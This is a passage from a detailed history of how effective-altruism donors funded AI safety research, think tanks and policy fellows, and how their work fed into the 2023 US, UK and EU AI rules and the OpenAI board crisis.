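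The winning projects covered much more than extinction. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI systems that explain their decisions, Michael Webb of Stanford studied AI's effects on the economy, and Heather Roff studied how people could keep "meaningful human control" over AI weapons. Other teams tried to make AI systems learn what people want by observing people's behaviour. Some of these subjects, such as explaining automated decisions, are now as much a part of AI ethics, which deals with harms AI already causes, as of AI safety. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that $1.5 million was for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge.

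Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could pay for. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that it also wanted to build the field. The competition was the first explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy feared that talented applicants might give up on the subject if they were rejected. It also saw some risk that attention to the field would bring "counterproductive regulation", though it expected the grant to reduce that risk on balance.

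Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, joined the review panel. Open Philanthropy reported in an April 2017 review of the results that he had argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and that ten did and four of those won grants. The Future of Life Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that had come out of the competition. Open Philanthropy claimed little of the credit because the competition would have gone ahead without its money. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy contributed, and six of those eight seemed to have gone fairly well.

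In the review, Open Philanthropy thought it would probably not have chosen any of the six policy and strategy projects itself. Another eight grants had gone to people or groups in the EA community who might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that academics would describe research they were already doing as safety research in order to get the money. The review is frank for a funder writing about its own grant, although one of the two people whose opinions it reports, Daniel Dewey, had helped run the competition.

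Many of the applicants and funders knew one another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, submitted two proposals. Its former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, was by then an analyst at GiveWell, and his successor, Nate Soares, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts, Helen Toner and Ben Hoffman. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. Toner and Muehlhauser later held important roles in AI policy, and Hoffman criticized the next big grant.

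### A seat on OpenAI's board

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to help launch a centre at Berkeley led by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described this as Open Philanthropy's biggest grant to the field so far. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took on oversight of its safety and governance work.

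Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says that the partnership mattered more than the money. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation that employed top researchers and was trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit best. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for alignment research (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

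Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing the risks. A modest chance of steering OpenAI therefore justified a large grant, by the same kind of reasoning that makes small probabilities of huge benefits attractive. MIRI, which did not build advanced AI, received $3.75 million over three years that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. That was an eighth of what OpenAI received over the same length of time.

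The personal ties were even closer than in 2015. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed this on the grant page, where it also said that it had based its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views. It was right to disclose the ties, but doing so could not make the advice independent.

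Hoffman (2017) thought the price was too high. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else from the deal, namely a safety funder's public endorsement. Open Philanthropy agreed that OpenAI had plenty of other funding and that the purpose of the grant was the relationship, but disagreed with Hoffman about which side gained more from it.

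That dispute is still hard to settle. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, but outsiders cannot check because board discussions are private. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. By then the Amodeis had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Christiano had also left. He later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The $30 million cannot have mattered much to a company that soon raised billions from Microsoft. The endorsement may have mattered more, and anyone who thinks OpenAI started a dangerous race has reason to consider that endorsement a mistake.

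### A think tank in Washington

Open Philanthropy's next large grant was for advice to governments. In January 2019 it recommended giving Georgetown University $55 million over five years to set up a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which would focus first on AI and national security. Muehlhauser, who had moved from GiveWell to Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant. Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence services, led the centre, and Toner became its director of strategy.

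In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy reasoned that people would demand government action more often as AI improved, and that this action could do great good or great harm depending on details nobody could yet foresee. It did not know which policies would be right, so it funded people who might be able to work them out when the time came. It also thought national-security officials worried too much about keeping ahead of other countries and too little about accidents and arms races.

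Open Philanthropy, the main funder of what became a large part of Washington's expertise on AI, again worried about regulation when it made its 2019 grant to CSET. It thought that CSET might draw attention to AI and cause "premature regulatory attention", and that heavy regulation could do harm at that stage. It made the grant partly because it believed CSET would be careful about this.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left in 2021 for a post in the Biden White House, and the next year he became president of RAND, a large policy research institute. CSET had received another $8 million in January 2021, according to Open Philanthropy. The support continued after Matheny left, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.9 million over three years. The three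 grants total about $102 million.

CSET used the money to build a staff of more than 50. Soon after the August 2021 grant, they had produced more than 120 reports in total. Its other donors gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, for example, records $2 million in 2019 for a programme on AI and cybersecurity.

Other members of the founding team also went into government. Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's first fellows, became Biden's special adviser on AI, and Michael Sulmeyer became assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. The evidence doesn't show that everyone on the team was an effective altruist. Sulmeyer had already worked at the Pentagon, and William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology. Working for an organisation with an EA-linked funder is very weak evidence of a person's beliefs. The case for a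 tie to effective altruism is stronger for Matheny, who had worked for years in global health and, in Open Philanthropy's view, broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

### Researchers at Oxford

The academic study of AI governance developed mainly at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the institute about £13 million for work on global catastrophic risks, including AI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led a group there that studied how governments and companies might manage advanced AI. In 2021 the group became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

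Members of the Oxford group soon took jobs at the companies and in the governments they had been studying. Dafoe went to DeepMind. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI and later became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Miles Brundage, who had been a research fellow at the Oxford institute, ran policy research at OpenAI. Toner was an affiliate of the group while she studied Chinese AI in Beijing, between her jobs at Open Philanthropy and CSET. Carrick Flynn, who had helped manage the group, also moved to CSET and then ran for Congress.

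Working at Oxford gave these people credentials and a few years to think about questions that few officials had yet asked. When governments began to ask those questions, not many other candidates had relevant experience. That would have given the group influence even if nobody had planned it, though Open Philanthropy clearly hoped for such influence.

### From five fellows to cohorts of a hundred

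MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) shows how a small grant could help create a supply of staff. In the programme, experienced researchers supervise people new to AI safety on a research project for a few months. It began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for AI safety work. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy gave the project $250,000 in 2019, less than 1% of what it had given OpenAI.

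The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. A later grant of $709,567 paid for up to ten mentors and their scholars to continue their work after the main programme. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and admits 4–7% of applicants. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger writes that alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes.

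This is a very good return on $250,000 if the programme caused those careers, but the 80% figure doesn't establish that. It comes from MATS itself, and a programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants will select people who are already determined to enter the field. Many would probably have found another way in. Later grants also paid for most of the growth, so the first grant accounts for only part of it. Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS's staff in December 2025, when the programme was already large.

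Even so, the programme shows why Open Philanthropy spent so much on training. Berger recalls that in the early years the field lacked people and a clear strategy more than money. A trained researcher can work on whatever turns out to matter, which is useful to a funder that doesn't yet know what will. But people who enter a field through the same few programmes may learn to think about it in the same way.

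### What sociologists found

That possibility interested Shazeda Ahmed, a specialist in AI ethics and in technology in China. She began to study the field in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton. She had known people in this close-knit community since graduate school at Berkeley, and wanted to see what would happen when Sam Bankman-Fried's money reached them. The researchers started with people who had received grants from the Future Fund, his new philanthropic fund. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) came out of this work.

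Ahmed and her co-authors studied the field's web forums and career advice, its forecasts of AI progress, its research papers and its prize competitions to learn how a community of this kind sustains itself. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

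They argue that recruitment and research support each other. For example, a computer science student might join a campus group, read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and decide to work on AI risk. She might then take a job at an AI company and read safety papers on the community's forums. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas also reach people who have never heard of the forums.

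In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that most recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. Much of their research appeared on forums without peer review, and others built on it very quickly because they thought the problem was urgent. At that speed, mistakes can spread before anyone outside the group has looked for them.

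Some people who took the money didn't belong to the community, so a list of grant recipients is a poor guide to who shares the movement's beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to pay for a term without teaching and thought of them as ordinary research grants. She has also met people in clothes with EA logos who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas.

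The study has some important limits:

- It deliberately leaves out the AI ethics community, so it cannot tell us whether AI safety is more insular than neighbouring fields.
- Starting from a list of grants makes people who took the money more visible than people in the field who did not.
- It describes how ideas spread but does not measure how much policy changed because of them. Ahmed herself told Overthink that the release of ChatGPT was the main reason for the sudden public interest in AI risk.

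The authors were not neutral either. Ahmed calls the attention to AI risk "hype", and the paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that the editors created for work about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher. One editor, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. This resembles the complaint that people on AI safety's forums check each other's work when they already agree. But much of what the study describes is easy to confirm from other evidence, including Open Philanthropy's disclosures about who lived with whom.

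Later work has mostly accepted the description and considered what to do about it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that its members will all make the same mistakes. It proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can challenge the results. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the field escaped some of academia's bad habits by working outside universities, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

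The separation also affected relations with AI ethics researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes AI safety and AI ethics as research silos whose researchers share many terms but have different motives. It traces the technical agenda of AI safety to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and says that effective altruism heavily influenced the field's direction. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote the 2016 paper while advising Open Philanthropy. In 2015 one competition had funded work on both safety and ethics problems. By 2022 the safety researchers had their own funders, forums and training, and much less reason to talk to people working on discrimination or surveillance.

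### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was the movement's best-known example of "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. He had first heard of the idea from MacAskill as a student. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and by early 2022 he was worth more than $20 billion on paper.

His foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, on improving humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead ran the fund. He had helped decide on the 2015 grant and had investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI. MacAskill was an adviser. To spend money quickly, the fund gave more than 100 outside people their own budgets and let them choose the recipients.

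In its first four months, to the end of June, the fund by its own count committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments. This was more than Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET combined. By September the total was about $160 million. The money went to AI safety, pandemic prevention, forecasting, prizes, and groups that recruited people into the movement. Ahmed and colleagues think the grants strengthened the EA and longtermist communities and helped shape how outsiders thought about AI.

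For a few months the existential-risk wing had two very rich backers instead of one. Organisations hired and signed leases expecting more money to follow, and people left secure jobs to work on Future Fund grants.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign

At the same time, Bankman-Fried became one of the largest donors in American politics. He gave about $5 million to groups supporting Joe Biden in 2020 and around $40 million in the 2022 elections, mostly to help Democrats. He later said he had given about as much to Republicans through channels that keep donors' names secret. Much of the disclosed money went to Protect Our Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). It supported candidates it thought would work to prevent pandemics.

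Protect Our Future spent more on Flynn than on any other candidate. He grew up poor in Oregon, worked on AI governance at Oxford and CSET, and then returned to the state to run in the Democratic primary for a new congressional district. He had never held office. Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million to support him, an extraordinary sum for a House primary. House Majority PAC, which has close ties to House Democratic leaders, spent about $1 million more.

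On 17 May 2022 Flynn received roughly 13,000 votes, about 18% of the total. Protect Our Future had spent nearly $800 for each of those votes. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37% and won the seat in November.

The advertisements made Flynn well known, but they also turned the source of the money into the main story of the race. His rivals joined in condemning the outside spending. The political committee of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, which supported Salinas, protested that House Majority PAC had taken sides against her. Flynn said he had never met Bankman-Fried, but he repeatedly had to explain why a cryptocurrency billionaire in the Bahamas wanted him in Congress.

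Flynn campaigned on jobs and pandemic prevention, and AI hardly came up, so the result is weak evidence about what voters think of AI rules. Protect Our Future also supported candidates who won, though many were already favourites, so the result doesn't show that such spending never works. It is better evidence that alliances matter, since Salinas had local supporters and years of relationships in the state party that money could not buy for Flynn. The race also put EA-linked donors in conflict with Latino Democrats who had no obvious reason to oppose preventing pandemics.

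### The collapse

In early November 2022 press reports about the finances of Bankman-Fried's companies led customers to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them all. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff and MacAskill had resigned the day before, warning grantees that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX had been using its customers' deposits, and prosecutors said that more than $100 million of that money had gone into political donations.

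Organisations that had already received their grants could lose them too. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can often recover payments it made in its last months to repay creditors. The Alignment Research Center, a group founded by Christiano, soon said it would return its $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed in 2023 to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

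The existential-risk wing suffered almost all of the direct financial damage, because the Future Fund had been set up to improve the long-term future. The fund's grantees lost promised payments, and the whole field lost a donor who might have given hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Open Philanthropy could not replace all of that money. It temporarily paused most new commitments to longtermist work and held the projects it did fund to a higher standard.

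Global health programmes lost little from FTX's collapse, but they also had a bad year in 2022. In July, four months before the collapse, Open Philanthropy cut its planned giving to GiveWell's recommended charities for the year from $500 million to $350 million, after a fall in the stock market had reduced its funds. Both wings of the movement turned to the same donors for help that year, though their problems were different.

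The damage to effective altruism's reputation was more evenly shared, because both wings used the name. A charity that bought mosquito nets could now face questions about fraud, even though it had nothing to do with FTX. The longtermists faced a harder question, because Bankman-Fried had defended taking enormous risks for the sake of expected value. MacAskill and other leading effective altruists condemned the fraud and said good ends could not justify it. Critics replied that a movement so devoted to large numbers should have expected someone to think they could.

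The community survived. When Ahmed and her colleagues began their study, she asked them why it would still be worth doing if the community had dissolved by 2023. In 2024 she told Hendrix that the opposite had happened. Most of the field's researchers and institutions predated the Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy was still paying many of them.

It did become much more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Tallinn was still giving tens of millions of dollars a year and the Future of Life Institute had its own endowment, but no other EA-linked donor could support think tanks, university centres and training programmes on the same scale. Other donors were slow to appear. Berger's growth figures for 2025 imply that in 2024 donors other than Good Ventures supplied only about $100 million of the roughly $650 million that Coefficient Giving directed.

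The couple were unlikely to run out of money. Forbes India estimated in late 2025 that they had given away more than $4 billion and still had about $11 billion of their own and another $10 billion in their foundation. The greater danger for grantees was that the couple would change their minds. An organisation that lost their support, or whose politics embarrassed them, had few other sources of grants that large.

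## Extinction risk reaches governments, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. By spring 2023, ministers and legislators in Washington, London and Brussels wanted advice on AI, and many of the people ready to give it had worked for years on grants from EA-linked donors. They reached governments through open letters, paid fellows, think tanks and ordinary lobbying. Extinction risk became a political issue within months, but the rules that governments adopted were much weaker than these groups had asked for.

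### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date. Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and eventually more than 31,000 other people signed. The institute also published policy recommendations, including outside audits of powerful models, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies and legal liability for harm.

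No major lab paused, and no government tried to force one to. The letter had more effect in Brussels, where twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act replied in April with a letter of their own. They disagreed with the original letter's more alarmist statements but shared some of its concerns. They promised rules for very powerful AI and called for an international summit.

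The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that had received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, published a one-sentence statement. The sentence, announced in the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award for their work on AI, signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. According to the centre's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the aim was to bring the subject into the "overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming eccentric.

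The statement worked by that standard. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said his government was looking at it very carefully, and in September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. But it did not call for any particular law, so people who disagreed about which laws to pass could all sign it. Altman, for example, signed while his company was lobbying the EU for lighter rules.

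### Fellows in Congress

Congressional staff do most of the detailed work on bills, and in 2023 few of them knew much about AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service offered to help. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had been on the launch team at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, where he found it risky to hire people who understood the technology but had no policy experience. He describes the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to offices and think tanks until they agree on a match. Horizon pays them while they work there for a year or two. Most received $105,000 a year, and recent graduates received $70,000.

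Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and paid almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation of these placements, which is summarised in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was running the Senate's inquiry into AI rules, and his three main allies on it, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who was planning a licensing system for AI, also had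 one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

The arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. But the Washington Examiner reports that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has called it a conflict of interest because the fellows might write rules in which their funder has a stake. Critics quoted by Politico also feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now.

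Zwetsloot replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the start, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology and that the host offices decide what fellows work on. Its other donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. By the time of the Washington Examiner's report, Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic offices, and some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

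The fellows' placements and funding are documented, but what the fellows changed mostly has to be inferred. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced AI in September 2023, but Altman had recommended licensing in May at a public hearing that Blumenthal chaired, so the idea need not have come from a fellow. Congress never passed the proposal, and Schumer's inquiry ended in 2024 with a list of priorities and no binding rules.

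The evidence is better that fellows worked on subjects the movement cares about. In one of its own profiles, Horizon credits a fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls", which many effective altruists favour as a way to keep advanced chips from China. Horizon would not have needed to tell her to do this. The movement's website advertises the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks, so people who already worry about such risks are more likely to apply.

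The amounts were small by Washington standards. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. But a fellow in a senator's office has access that a lobbyist can't easily buy.

### RAND and Biden's order

In December 2023, Politico published its second investigation, about RAND, whose president, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's first director. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he chose to spend it on a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October, on the same terms. Open Philanthropy separately gave $14 million for biosecurity.

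On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which, among other things, required companies to report the training of very powerful models to the government. Six weeks earlier Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in Biden's White House, recommended six measures to a Senate subcommittee. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, suggested that security rules could apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order used the same threshold for its reporting rule.

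The threshold counts every operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication, done during training. (KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) mistakenly gives the figure as a speed per second, a common error.) One of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard for AI training in 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 28 million chip-hours, or almost four months on 10,000 chips. Alstott described the threshold as several times the number of operations used to train any AI system so far, so it would apply to the next generation of models but not to existing ones.

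A letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), claims that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. It covers most of the same subjects, but it is much weaker:

| Alstott's recommendation | Biden's order |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and identify customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters that can do more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips; the Commerce Department proposes rules on identifying foreign cloud customers |
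| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them against theft | Developers report what protection they have |
| Independent assessors test these models, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers report the results of their own safety tests; no power to stop a release |
| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | No clear counterpart |
| Gene-synthesis companies identify their customers | A screening framework, compulsory only for buyers with federal research funding |
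| Screening covers synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with details left for later |

RAND's involvement in the order is well established. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due the following week. A RAND spokesperson later described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported a larger contribution, with Alstott and others at RAND supplying substantial written drafts, especially for the section with the reporting rule. RAND also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, though all of these accounts could be true if his staff did the work.

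The match and the timing suggest that the number itself also came from RAND, but no published draft shows who put it in. Other groups were working on the same problem. CNAS, another Washington think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, made recommendations to the White House on frontier models that July in its *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence” Request for Information* (2023). The same month, seven companies promised the White House that they would have their next, more powerful models tested, and a threshold just above existing models fits that promise too. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had also added to the president's concern.

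The claim that Open Philanthropy bought the policy has the least support. The October gift came when the order was almost finished, and nothing public shows that the funder asked for a threshold. But the funder and grantee did think alike. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the April gift, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* the same month. He suggested security requirements, independent testing, tracking of large clusters, and legal protection for companies that cooperate on safety, all of which resemble Alstott's recommendations. A donor who gives discretionary money to someone who already agrees with him doesn't need to ask for anything, though the gift still helps that person's views reach more people.

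Cruz went further and treated RAND's role as part of a plan by big AI companies to protect themselves. In his letter, he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which is wrong, because most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He was more accurate about personal ties. Matheny had sat on Horizon's board and on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, but he left the trust in December 2023, nine months before Cruz described him as a current member.

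Such ties can easily mislead, as in the case of Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) found that Matheny had brought him into the White House from CSET under the same 1970 law that covers fellows. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan says that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper criticizes the arrangement but warns that ties to CSET don't prove that its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

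### Arguments about the threshold

The case for counting operations is practical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers can estimate the number before training and regulators can check it afterwards. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs tens of millions of dollars, so the rule doesn't affect universities or small companies. Models trained with more computing power also tend to be more capable, although particular abilities can appear suddenly.

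The main weakness of a computing threshold is that algorithms improve. The same article cites research that better algorithms have the effect of doubling computing power about every nine months. After three years, a developer could therefore match the original 10²⁶ model with about a sixteenth of the operations and would have nothing to report. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in a July 2024 paper, quoted by KSL, that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics to measure risk. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face objected that widely used smaller models could do more harm to society than the largest ones. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, conceded that thresholds miss some of what matters, but called that a poor argument for doing nothing.

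The threshold seems reasonable for a rule that only requires a report, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe. The American rule was never properly tested, because Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

### London and Bletchley

Britain created an institution but no binding rules. In April 2023 Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an investor in Anthropic and other AI companies and had just argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Paul Christiano and Bengio joined the advisory board. The taskforce's first partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, which Christiano's Alignment Research Center had set up to test models for dangerous abilities.

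Politico reported on these ties in September 2023 and said that people close to effective altruism had shifted the government's attention to extreme risks. The appointments are documented. The government also had its own reasons. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on a subject that the EU and the United States had not yet settled, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed existential threats with him in person in May.

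In November Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Safety groups wanted governments to accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic and to test it themselves. They achieved much of the first goal. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It mentions loss of control, biotechnology and cyberattacks, as well as bias and privacy. The declaration does not use the word "extinction" and is not binding. Companies separately and voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models.

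Sunak had said the week before that Britain would not rush to regulate. The lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce and gave the state its own staff to examine models. This was a gain for groups that had complained for years that only the companies understood the technology.

More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other organisations wrote to Sunak before the summit to protest that it had marginalised the people most affected by AI. Kamala Harris, Biden's vice-president, made a similar point in London, arguing that when an old man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, that is existential for him.

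### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The EU was the only one of the three to write lasting law. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI by intended use, so software for hiring or credit scoring would face strict rules. This left a gap for models that can write, code and answer questions, because they have no single intended use. From 2021, the Future of Life Institute lobbied for a wider ban on manipulation by AI and for the act to cover these general-purpose systems. It argued that if the act left them out, the duties would fall on the small companies that build on such systems but cannot see or fix the flaws inside them.

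AI ethics researchers also wanted this gap closed and asked legislators for nearly the same thing, but for different reasons. In April 2023 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and several colleagues published a brief, signed by more than 50 experts, calling for general-purpose AI to be covered throughout its development. The brief cited problems including biased training data and companies' attempts to shift responsibility to their customers.

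In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU's AI Act use codes of conduct instead of binding duties for general-purpose models, after lobbying by the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Negotiators reached a deal in December, and the act became law in 2024. It requires all developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation and a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold (Fenwick, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*).

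The final law therefore covered general-purpose models and had a somewhat broader ban on manipulation, as the Future of Life Institute had wanted, but it didn't require outside audits or a licence before training. It is hard to say how much credit the institute deserves. EU governments added general-purpose AI to their version in 2022, before ChatGPT, when few other groups had made it a priority, which supports the institute's claim to have had an early influence. After ChatGPT, though, leaving such models out would have been hard to defend regardless of lobbying.

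The act's preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks, a phrase taken from the Bletchley declaration. The passage also lists discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

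Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy before joining CSET. McCauley had been on the British board of Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and was an adjunct scientist at RAND. Many investors and commentators concluded that effective altruists had tried to destroy the company out of fear of AI.

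The evidence for that is weak. Four directors voted to dismiss Altman, and two of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, had no known ties to the movement. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, based largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner has said that Altman misled the board about the company's safety processes and hid his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in 2024 that trust had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

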